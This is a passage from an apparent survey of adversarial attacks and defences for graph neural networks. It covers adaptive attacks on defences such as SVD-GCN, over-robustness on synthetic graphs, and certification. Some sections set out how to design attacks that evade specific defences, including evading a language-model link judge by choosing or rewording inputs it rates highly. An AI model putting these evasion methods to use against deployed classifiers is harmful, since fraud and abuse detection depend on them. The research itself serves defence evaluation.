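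SVD-GCN ignores the words and looks for links that don't fit the overall pattern of the graph. The singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by their strength σ:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The defence replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with A_r, which keeps only the r strongest patterns of links. In a citation graph, a strong pattern might be a dense group of papers that cite one another, or a hub and its neighbours. A single link between two obscure papers belongs to no strong pattern, so it mostly disappears. Entezari and colleagues proposed this defence in 2020, after finding that Nettack's changes showed up mainly in the weak patterns. Almost all entries of A_r are non-zero, so on a large graph it needs far more memory than the original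 sparse matrix.

Pro-GNN learns a new graph S together with the model's weights. It minimises

$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top} L_S X) + \gamma\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta, S)$$

The first term of Pro-GNN's training loss keeps the learned graph, S, close to the graph the defender received. The other terms favour few links, low rank, similar features in linked nodes, and accurate predictions on the labelled nodes. In the 2020 paper that introduced it, Pro-GNN correctly classified 69.7% of Cora's test papers after Metattack had changed 25% of the links, compared with 47.5% for a GCN.

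Pro-GNN takes a lot of computation. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, timed several defences on PubMed. Pro-GNN took just over two hours, compared with 3.5 seconds for Jaccard-GCN and 2.3 seconds for a plain GCN. On ogbn-arxiv, Pro-GNN ran out of memory.

### Changing the model instead of the graph

RGCN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, represents each node by a mean and a variance instead of a single list of numbers. When the network averages over a node's neighbours, it gives less weight to those with large variances. The hope is that attacked nodes will have large variances because their neighbours contradict one another.

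GNNGuard compares linked nodes by the cosine similarity of their representations, gives dissimilar neighbours less weight and removes the links to the least similar. It repeats the comparison at every layer, so it can use what the model has learned as well as the raw features. Zhang and Zitnik, who introduced it in 2020, reported that it beat earlier defences by 15.3% on average.

Soft Median replaces the average with something close to a median. Statisticians measure the robustness of such estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of samples an attacker must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/n for a mean of n values, because one extreme value is enough, and one half for a median, which is the best possible.

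In the first worked example, the target and its two neighbours each had a score of +1, and one added neighbour at −4 made the average negative. The median of 1, 1, 1 and −4 is still 1, and a second fake neighbour doesn't change it. With three fakes, the median drops to −1.5 and the prediction flips. If the target had fifty genuine neighbours at +1, an attacker would need 51 fakes to flip the prediction, compared with 13 under plain averaging.

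An exact median is awkward to train, so Soft Median gives neighbour v a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_v - m\|}{T\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

where x_v is the neighbour's current list of D numbers, m is the median of each number across the neighbourhood, and T sets how strict the weighting is. A very small T selects the neighbour closest to the median, while a very large one brings back the ordinary mean. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann had introduced a close relative, Soft Medoid, in 2020. They reported that it raised provable robustness by a factor of 3 on Cora-ML and 5.5 on Citeseer.

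The breakdown point offers less protection than it seems to on citation graphs. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so a handful of fake links is enough to outnumber the genuine ones. The version of Soft Median used in most comparisons therefore first adds weighted links to more distant nodes, which gives the median more genuine values. Even below the breakdown point, the result is only guaranteed not to move arbitrarily far, and a small shift may be enough to change a prediction.

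GRAND, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes from research on learning with few labels. During training it repeatedly deletes the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the remaining features along the links, and penalises the model if its predictions differ between these random versions. A model trained this way should depend less on any one neighbour. In their tests, GRAND reached 85.4% accuracy on the clean Cora graph, about four points above a GCN.

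### Good results against attackers who ignore the defence

Jia and colleagues re-ran five of these defences in 2026 against ordinary versions of Nettack and Metattack. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Metattack could change 25% of the links, and Nettack targeted nodes with more than ten links.

| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
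| GCN | 83.7 | 57.8 | 53.1 | 46.1 |
| RGCN | 82.9 | 59.0 | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| SVD-GCN | 78.2 | 74.7 | 61.9 | 82.8 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.2 | 69.7 | 63.4 | 72.1 |
| GNNGuard | 78.9 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 83.4 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.7 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 84.2 |

Neither attack in the table was adaptive, so the results mostly measure how many of the changes each defence happens to remove. Against these attacks, all the defences except RGCN look very useful, and the simple word comparison from 2019 does best. On PubMed it seems to undo almost all of the attack.

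### Designing an attack for each defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues worked on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and repeated each experiment on five splits. They attacked single nodes and whole test sets, before and after training. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and which part of it is supposed to stop an attack.
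2. Look for obvious weaknesses, for instance by reusing changes that worked on a related model. Against a single node, it may be enough to try every possible link change and keep the most harmful one.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. A quick one shows whether the approach works, and a stronger one can follow.
4. Repair the gradient where the defence breaks it. Deleting links below a threshold, for example, gives no gradient for the deleted links. The attacker can leave this step out while searching for changes, or replace it with a smooth approximation.
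5. Choose a loss that rewards new errors. The usual training loss keeps growing on nodes that are already misclassified, so an attacker who maximises it wastes changes on them.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size and number of steps, as carefully as a developer tunes a model.

The final evaluation always uses the complete defence, including any part that the attacker left out or approximated during the search.

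For poisoning they developed Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's gradient with the projected gradient descent of Xu and colleagues. If P holds a number between 0 and 1 for each possible change, the attack repeats

$$P \leftarrow \Pi\left[\,P + \eta\,\nabla_P\, L_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*(P)}(A, P)\right)\right]$$

At every step, the attack trains the defended model on the partly altered graph to get the weights θ*(P), then differentiates through that training run. Unlike Metattack, it can undo a change, and it often did more damage. When Mujkanovic and colleagues computed this gradient for Pro-GNN, they left the low-rank term out of the training run because differentiating through that term was impractical.

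### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

SVD-GCN was difficult to attack for two reasons. Nettack chose links that the decomposition then removed, so most of its budget had no effect. Gradient attacks on the defended model also did badly, because the derivative of the decomposition requires dividing by the gaps between singular values. Many of these values are nearly equal in a sparse graph, so the gradient is enormous for some links and changes unpredictably from one step to the next. Attacks that fail for this reason can easily make a defence look robust.

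Mujkanovic and colleagues solved both problems by separating the clean graph A from the attacker's changes δA. They replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) of the whole altered graph with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ \mathrm{Weight}(A)$$

where ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The attacker calculates the first term once, from the clean graph. The weight of a possible link estimates how much of it would survive, based on how well it lines up with the strong patterns. The approximation has a well-behaved gradient, because nobody has to differentiate through the decomposition.

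A simplified calculation shows which links survive. Let p_u be the share of node u that the r retained patterns capture, a number between 0 and 1 that adds up to r over all the nodes. If the discarded patterns are weak and the two nodes have little overlap, the share of a new link between u and v that remains is about

$$1 - (1 - p_u)(1 - p_v)$$

Suppose the defence keeps 50 patterns from Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes. p then averages 50/2,810, or 0.018, and a link between two average nodes keeps less than 4% of its strength. But strong patterns are often concentrated on a few well-connected nodes. If one of these has p = 0.8, its link to an average node keeps about 80% of its strength.

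This fits the finding that links to high-degree nodes worked best against SVD-GCN. Nettack had seemed harmless because it mostly chooses links between low-degree nodes, which have more weight in a GCN's average. Once the attacker also considered which links would survive, SVD-GCN collapsed and did worse than a GCN with no defence. The same weights can be built into Nettack's score so that it stops wasting its budget.

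### What remained of the seven defences

A single budget can give a misleading comparison, because one defence may do better against small attacks and another against large ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore drew a curve c(b) of accuracy at each budget b and measured the area under it. In their relative version, only accuracy above that of a network that ignores the links counts:

$$\int_0^{b_0} \left[c(b) - a_{\text{no links}}\right] db$$

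Here b₀ is the budget at which the GNN's performance falls to that of a network without links. Beyond that budget, a defender would do better to ignore the links. The result is scaled so that 0% means no advantage over ignoring the links and 100% means perfect robustness.

Custom attacks lowered these robustness estimates by about 40% on average. The estimates measure the area between a defended GNN's accuracy and that of a network that doesn't use links, as the attacker changes more links, so a 40% reduction isn't a 40-point drop in accuracy. Suppose the network without links is right 60% of the time, and the GNN's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% as the attacker changes up to 10% of the links. The area is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. If a better attack brings the GNN to 60% by changing 6% of the links, the area is 60, which is 40% less.

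Almost half the defences did worse than a properly tuned GCN. Part of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore came from weak baselines as well as weak attacks.

The results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, held up better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Both are small citation graphs, and researchers developed most of the defences on one or both of them. If a ranking doesn't carry over between these two, there is little reason to expect it to hold on a payment network. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly couldn't test larger graphs because the defences didn't scale to them.

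The defences also had different weak points. Attacks got past SVD-GCN through links to hubs, while deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Pro-GNN, so no single altered graph is likely to defeat every defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test. A defence that fails on them is weak, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

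### Adversarial training and the remembered graph

In research on images, adversarial training is one of the few defences that has survived years of adaptive attacks. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{v \text{ labelled}} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_v,\, y_v\right)$$

Adversarial training involves altering the graph to hurt the current model, updating the weights on the altered graph, and repeating. Xu and colleagues reported gains from this for GNNs in 2019, but Gosch and colleagues found that most of those gains came from self-training, another part of the procedure.

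In self-training, a first model trains normally on the clean graph and predicts a label for every unlabelled node. A second model then trains on both the real labels and these predictions. In the transductive setting the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model trains on clean-graph predictions for the same nodes it is tested on. In a citation graph, it can learn to predict those labels from each paper's words alone, so an attacker who later changes the paper's links achieves very little.

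Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training on Cora. Self-training alone gave a GCN most of its improvement under attack, and adding adversarial training helped only slightly. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the GCN less robust. The model that had memorised its answers for Cora used both methods and a more flexible architecture, which could make predictions without using the links.

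### Testing on nodes the model has not seen

Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph so that self-training could not leak the answers. They held out 10% of the nodes for testing and designed each attack for the model it targeted.

They also changed the model. A GCN mixes neighbours' data in a fixed way, so adversarial training can alter its weights but not how far it trusts the links. GPRGNN learns this as well. It first turns each node's own features into class scores H, and then computes

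$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

where γ₀ is the importance of the node's own scores, γ₁ that of its direct neighbours, and so on. If attacks during training keep corrupting the nearest neighbours, the model can change these numbers.

Adversarial training is of little use if the attacker in training can change too many of a node's links. On Karate Club, a small social network, a GPRGNN trained with no limit per node learned to ignore the links almost completely, which made it robust but no more useful than a model without a graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore developed an attack that keeps to a total budget and changes at most half of any one node's links. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer in per cent, with a budget of 25%. The adversarially trained models were trained under the limit per node.

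| Model | No attack | Attack with a limit per node | Attack without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft Median | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

With both changes, the model lost 3.6 points under the more realistic attack, while the GCN lost almost 27. Either change alone helped little. Soft Median, one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, also kept a clear advantage over the GCN here.

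The 25% budget is smaller than it sounds because it is a share of half the combined degree of the test nodes, not of all the links in the graph. With an average degree of four, it allows one changed link for every two test nodes. The GCN's large loss from so few changes is rather alarming, and it makes the defended model's result more impressive.

The gains were similar on other graphs. Under the attack with a limit per node, the adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 74.4% on Cora-ML and 74.7% on PubMed, compared with 48.5% and 52.8% for a GCN. On WikiCS, a denser graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, it reached 62.8%, compared with 35.4% for the GCN. The gain on Squirrel was also large, but duplicated articles in that dataset make the result hard to interpret.

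This is much better evidence than earlier defences had, but the results are averages over only three splits and cover only evasion. Under poisoning, even the "clean" graph that adversarial training starts from would already be corrupted.

### Newer defences against changed links

The call for adaptive attacks had a limited effect. In 2026 Jia and colleagues proposed KCES, which deletes the links that most affect a measure of how hard the classification task is:

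$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^{\top} H^{-1} y}{N}$$

H is a table of similarities between nodes after each node's features are averaged with its neighbours', and y holds the labels, which the defence guesses by clustering similar nodes. A link's score is the absolute change in GKC when that link is removed. GKC comes from a theorem that bounds a simplified GNN's error on new data, but because the score ignores the direction of the change, a harmful link and a very helpful one can both score high. The case for deleting high-scoring links therefore rests on experiments, in which Metattack's links tend to score high and deleting high-scoring links raises accuracy after the attack.

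In the setting of the earlier table, KCES reached 83.0% on Cora and 86.5% on PubMed under Metattack, ahead of all the older defences. But the attacks in these main experiments were not adapted to KCES. An adaptive attacker would look for harmful links that KCES gives low scores, just as the attack on SVD-GCN looked for links that survive the decomposition.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with attacks. On the Flickr graph with no attack, KCES was 76.3% accurate, Jaccard-GCN 74.0% and the GCN 56.2%. Many of the graph's original links apparently mislead a GCN, so any method that deletes enough of them will score well with or without an attacker.

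*GJDNet* (2026) reports better accuracy than other defences on Cora, Citeseer and an Amazon product graph under the Min-Max poisoning attack of Xu and colleagues. On PubMed, an older method that relies on feature similarity did better when the attacker changed at least 10% of the links. The tests also included Nettack, but in their standard forms neither Nettack nor Min-Max takes account of a defence.

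*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes GCORN, which restricts the model's weights so that they amplify changes in the input less. GCORN beat Jaccard-GCN, RGCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and one other method in 8 of 12 tests with altered links. Custom attacks had already weakened four of those five methods in 2022, so this is a weak test. It is unknown how GJDNet and GCORN would do against attacks designed for them.

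In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on how far an attack can move a GCN's output. The limit grows with the size of the model's starting weights and the number of training rounds t, both of which developers choose anyway. In benchmark attacks, changing the starting weights made a difference of up to 50%. Trying this takes almost no extra work, but the theorem is a weak guide to how much robustness to expect, because its limit contains a factor of 2ᵗ for every layer, which is about 10⁶⁰ after 200 rounds. Ennadir and colleagues note that a sharper version grows only about linearly if each training step is very small. Their evidence comes from benchmark attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would survive an adaptive attack.

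### Asking a language model which links belong

Jaccard-GCN counts shared words, so it misses the similarity between two papers that cover the same topic in different vocabulary. Language models can compare what the texts mean. The simplest way to use them is to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and delete links between nodes whose embeddings differ too much. Ma and colleagues tested this on graphs that had been poisoned with Metattack. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent, with embeddings from TAPE, a method that also prompts a language model to explain each paper's or product's likely category.

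| Graph | No attack | After Metattack | After deleting dissimilar links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| PubMed | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Amazon products (sample) | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Recent papers from 2023 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

The filter more than offset the damage from the attack on three of the four graphs, but had no effect on Cora. Older defences were much less reliable. On the poisoned product graph, RGCN scored 45.4%, while an undefended GCN with ordinary word features scored 63.8%, so the defence lowered the score far more than the attack did.

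The attackers didn't know which model they were attacking and didn't try to evade the filter. Better embeddings make the filter more accurate, but it still deletes links based on similarity, so it is vulnerable to the kind of attack Chen and colleagues used against earlier filters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, went further by having a language model judge each link. They first found that better text features reduced the damage from attacks but did not prevent it. With 20% of the links changed by Metattack on Cora and PubMed, six models with language-model features lost 23.1% of their accuracy on average, while a plain GCN lost 35.5%. Metattack did far more damage here than in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

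Their defence, LLM4RGNN, starts with GPT-4, which rates the relevance of two papers to each other from 1 to 6 based on their texts. Rating every pair of papers in PubMed this way would have cost about $9.7 million. Zhang and colleagues instead collected GPT-4's ratings and explanations for 26,518 links in a separate citation graph, and used them to train Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that they could run themselves. Mistral-7B rates every existing link in an attacked graph, and the defence deletes those with low ratings. A third, even smaller model then suggests missing links to add.

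On papers from ogbn-arxiv, Metattack with a 20% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy to 34.0%, and LLM4RGNN brought it back to 69.2%, slightly above the defended model's accuracy with no attack. LLM4RGNN's training examples included links made by Metattack, which may have helped. DICE is a fairer test because it was not used in training. When DICE changed 40% of Cora's links, LLM4RGNN raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.5%.

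Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker had a copy of the trained Mistral-7B and added only links that the model rated 4 or higher. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on PubMed.

| Links changed | Ordinary Metattack, no defence | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, LLM4RGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.3 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 81.5 | 84.8 |

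The two columns without a defence show that restricting the attacker to plausible links cut the damage at a 10% budget from about 18 points to 4. A judge that forces attackers to use such links is therefore useful, even though it can't detect the links afterwards.

It is still only a partial test. The attack avoided the rating threshold but didn't target the part of the defence that adds links, and it was run on only one graph. It also didn't change the texts, although someone who writes a fake paper or profile can choose the wording as well as the links, and could keep revising the text until the model gives it a high rating. A payment network may have hardly any text for the model to use.

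Altered text is a particular problem when the language model itself makes the prediction with help from the graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) found that similarity filters fail when the attacker also alters the features they compare. Its own defence, GALGUARD, first asks a language model to find and correct suspicious features, then applies ordinary GNN defences to the links. It is unknown how well GALGUARD would withstand an adaptive attacker who looks for changes that the corrector accepts. *TrustGLM* (2025) tested similar systems with altered text, links and prompts, and found that no single defence worked against all three.

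## Synthetic graphs where the right answer is known

Nearly all the experiments so far count a changed prediction as an error, which assumes that the attack did not change the right answer. Anyone can check this with images, because a photograph of a cat with slight noise added is still a photograph of a cat. But if an attacker gives a paper on neural networks ten new links to papers on genetics, most of the evidence in the graph may now point to genetics. A model that switches its prediction may be responding correctly to that evidence.

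On a citation graph, nobody can settle this by inspection. Nettack's degree test doesn't settle it either, because the degree distribution has what Mujkanovic and colleagues call an "opaque relationship to the local class labels". In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) give an example of what the test can miss. If one link joins two liberal blogs and another joins two conservative ones, their ends can be swapped so that each liberal blog links to a conservative one. Enough of these swaps can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing any node's degree.

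Gosch and colleagues therefore turned to artificial graphs, where they could calculate the best possible answer before and after every change.

### The contextual stochastic block model

The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) is a recipe for generating random graphs with classes and features. In the version that Gosch and colleagues used, each new node goes through three steps:

1. A coin toss decides which of two classes it belongs to.
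2. Its features come from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is K.
3. It links to each existing node with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't.

Each synthetic graph has 1,000 nodes. Two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't, so the average node has 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora. At K = 0.1 a node's features are almost no help in predicting its class, while at K = 5 they are nearly always enough to identify it.

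Because the recipe is known, so is the best possible classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the links and the classes of the existing nodes. Statisticians call it the Bayes-optimal classifier. Suppose the two classes are equally large, the standard deviation is 1, and a node with features x has a links to the first class and b to the second. Then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{first class})}{P(\text{second class})} = 2\mu^{\top}x + (a-b)\,\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

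With these values of p and q, the last logarithm is 1.44, so each link to a class multiplies the odds in its favour by about 4.2.

### Three links that change the right answer

At K = 1, if a node of the first class has three links to its own class and one to the other, its links contribute a net 2 × 1.44 = 2.88 to the log-odds. A typical node's features add 0.5, for a total of 3.38, or odds of about 29 to 1 in favour of the first class.

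An attacker now adds links to nodes of the second class. The first link cuts the odds to 7 to 1 and the second to 1.6 to 1. After the third, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the second class, so a classifier that still predicts the first class is no longer giving the best answer. The usual budgets would allow more changes to this node, four under Mujkanovic and colleagues' budget and six under Nettack's original rule.

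Deleting a link between a node and its own class shifts the odds exactly as much as adding a link to the other class. Gosch and colleagues proved that no other set of link changes can alter the best possible prediction with fewer changes.

The number of changes needed depends heavily on the node's degree but hardly at all on the number of nodes in the graph. In a graph of ten million nodes with the same average degrees, p and q would both be 10,000 times smaller, but their ratio would be the same, so three links would still be enough. A node with 80 links to its own class and 20 to the other would need about 61 changes.

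### How often ordinary budgets go too far

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to nodes of the other class and recalculated the right answer. The first two rows of the table show the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and the other rows show the share of nodes whose right answer changed. All values are percentages.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
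| Best accuracy, features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best accuracy, features and links | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Answer changed by 1 link | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| By 2 links | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| By 4 links | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| By as many links as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
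| By the degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, Nettack's budget, which is the node's degree plus two, is enough to change the right answer for practically every node. This is close to the worst case because every added link goes to the wrong class, but real attacks choose similar links. When Nettack chose the changes and used its whole budget, the right answer changed for 90% of nodes at K = 1.

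### Over-robustness

If a model keeps its original prediction after the right answer has changed, an ordinary robustness test counts the mistake as robustness. Gosch and colleagues call such mistakes over-robustness. A model f is over-robust at a node if it agrees with the best classifier g on the clean graph, and some permitted change to the graph alters g's prediction but not f's.

To measure it, they count how many changes the model's prediction withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. This gives the conventional robustness R(f). R(f, g) is the same average, but counts only the changes made before the right answer switches. The over-robust share is

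$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

In the example above, suppose a GCN's prediction stays the same through all four changes allowed by a budget equal to the node's degree. The right answer switches at the third change, so only the first two count toward R(f, g). For that node alone, R(f) is 4/4, R(f, g) is 2/4, and half the measured robustness is over-robustness.

The table shows the over-robust share in per cent at K = 1, with the degree as the budget. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. "With LP" means that label propagation is applied to the model's predictions.

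| Model | Weak attack | Weak attack, with LP | Nettack | Nettack, with LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 25.7 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| GAT | 26.6 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 26.8 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| Network that ignores links | 30.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 10.2 |
| Label propagation alone | 11.3 | – | 5.6 | – |

Three other GNNs gave similar results under the weak attack. This is probably because a GNN uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels. If a neighbour is from a different class but its features look like those of the target's class, it tends to reinforce the old prediction, even though its label is evidence against that prediction.

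Label propagation does use those labels. Gosch and colleagues combined it with a GNN by repeating

$$F \leftarrow \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

where Y holds the known labels and, for nodes without one, the GNN's predictions. This reduced over-robustness for every model in the table and raised the GCN's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.6%.

However, label propagation alone was 89.2% accurate at K = 1, while none of the six GNNs reached 83%. Much of their over-robustness at K = 1 may therefore be due to their failing to learn how informative the links were. At K = 3, the GCN was more accurate than label propagation, and its over-robust share under the weak attack was only 5.2%.

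### Accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Researchers who work on images have often argued that a model must give up some accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues proved that this trade-off disappears for a newly added node if robustness counts only up to the point where the right answer changes. They considered a model that minimises

$$L(f) + \lambda\left[\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\right]$$

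where L is the ordinary error rate. L_adv and L_over reflect how often an attacker can find a change that fools the model or exposes over-robustness. Any model that minimises this sum is Bayes-optimal.

The proof assumes that the reference g is Bayes-optimal, that the models under consideration include a Bayes-optimal one, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the definitions. A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible error, and its predictions match those of g, so both robustness terms are zero. The theorem doesn't show that a GNN can represent this classifier or that training would find it.

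A classifier can have low robustness losses and still be inaccurate. One that always gives the opposite of the best answer scores zero on both losses, because they are defined only for nodes it classified correctly to begin with. At K = 1, it would be right about 8% of the time.

### What this does to the attack results

The objection matters most when the budget equals or exceeds the target's degree, and it doesn't make the early attacks on undefended models meaningless. Under Nettack, only 6% of the GCN's measured robustness at K = 1 was over-robustness, so its predictions mostly changed before the right answer did, which makes those changes real errors. The objection applies even less to one-link attacks, since a single link changed the right answer for fewer than one node in ten at K = 1.

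Over-robustness can inflate the measured robustness of defended models more than that of undefended ones. A model that withstood every change Nettack made within a budget of the node's degree would appear perfectly robust, but at K = 1 about 28% of that robustness would be over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues ask what kind of robustness defences improve, but they can't answer this because they tested only undefended models.

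Testing with weak attacks can also rank models' robustness incorrectly. Under DICE, label propagation looked like the least robust method by a wide margin, but at K = 0.5 and below it was the most robust once the evaluation accounted for changes to the right answer. With strong attacks the usual rankings mostly stayed the same, which is another reason to use adaptive attacks.

A global budget makes the problem harder to see because the attacker can concentrate changes on a few nodes. In their later paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues found that most of the nodes successfully attacked on Cora-ML had received more changes than they had links. Even their limit of half a node's degree, which they lowered to a quarter on ogbn-arxiv, may be too generous for some nodes. The half-degree limit allows two changes to a node with four links, and on the synthetic graphs two changes altered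 the right answer for a quarter of all nodes at K = 1.

### Do real graphs behave the same way?

The CSBM is much simpler than a real graph. It has two classes, normally distributed features and no hubs. Once the classes are set, each link forms independently of the others, whereas in a citation graph two papers that cite the same work are more likely to cite each other. Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments on a second kind of synthetic graph that does have hubs and found similar amounts of over-robustness. Adding Nettack's degree test made almost no difference. Jo and colleagues object that the analysis works only where the best classifier is known, and that it is hard to extend to real graphs.

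Gosch and colleagues do offer indirect evidence from real graphs. They trained GCNs on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, then linked each test paper to more and more papers from a single wrong class, most similar first, until the prediction changed. On Cora-ML, the prediction for the median paper with one original link changed only after more than ten links were added. With only 20 training labels per class, papers with one original link withstood an average of over 40 added links on each of the four smaller graphs when those links went to the class that was hardest to push them into. On PubMed, most predictions stayed the same even after 128 added links, the most the experiment allowed.

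A paper with one citation probably shouldn't keep its predicted topic after gaining 40 links to another field, unless its words are extremely distinctive. But nobody knows the right answer for these papers, and Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the predictions hardest to change are over-robust. Label propagation reduced the number of links needed to change a prediction and left accuracy about the same, as one would expect if they are right.

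A more basic problem with applying the idea to fraud is that the Bayes-optimal classifier treats every link as if the normal process had produced it. If a fraudster links to ten honest accounts as camouflage, the account is still fraudulent, and a model is right to ignore the new links. But in an example from Gosch and colleagues, an attacker takes over a genuine social-media account. Its new links may be the best sign that something has changed, and a model that ignores them will miss the attack. So whether ignoring new links is a fault depends on what the label means and who made the links, and a CSBM represents neither.

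### Tasks with an exact answer

Some later studies avoid the dispute by choosing tasks where the right answer can be calculated after every change to the graph. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had GNNs count small patterns, such as loops of four nodes, and found that changes which left the count the same could still make their answers wrong, which is an error under any definition.

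Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested for the opposite fault. Their models had to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. Attaching a second graph through one link can't change which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching it through two links can, and an exact algorithm can be used to check when it does.

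A graph transformer is a model in which nodes can exchange information without being linked. On graphs of 16 nodes, training one to ignore attachments through a single link reduced the share of harmless attachments that changed its output from 2.9% to between 0.5% and 2.0%, depending on the training method. But the model also responded to fewer of the attachments that did change the correct answer, down from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%. Accuracy on unaltered graphs stayed about the same, so the usual tests would have shown only an improvement.

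This is evidence that making a model more robust can also make it miss changes that matter. It is much stronger evidence than the unchanged predictions on Cora-ML, although the task is very different from classifying papers or accounts. Dong and Qin avoided this problem by running the conventionally trained model separately on each part of the graph that stays connected when any single link or node is removed. Harmless attachments then no longer changed the model's output, and it responded to the attachments that mattered as well as before.

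## Proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate proves that no change allowed by its threat model can alter a particular prediction. It does not cover other changes, so adding one link may still change a prediction certified against twelve altered words.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Some papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. But certified accuracy is still calculated with the original labels, and changing many of a low-degree node's links can change its true label. A certificate that covers so many changes may therefore prove over-robustness, meaning that the model keeps its prediction when the correct answer has changed.

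### Changed words

Zügner and Günnemann certified GCNs against word changes by computing a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The exact margin is hard to compute because each word is either present or absent and the ReLU makes the network non-linear. They relaxed both constraints by letting each word take any value between 0 and 1 and replacing each ReLU with a range of possible outputs.

Suppose the permitted changes can bring a ReLU's input x anywhere between R = −1 and S = 3. The relaxed output h can take any value that satisfies

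$$\max(0, x) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{S\,(x - R)}{S - R}$$

At x = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxed output can be anything up to 0.75. These constraints are linear, so a computer can bound the lowest margin quickly. The relaxed network allows every output the real network can produce, as well as others, so its lowest margin is never higher than the real network's.

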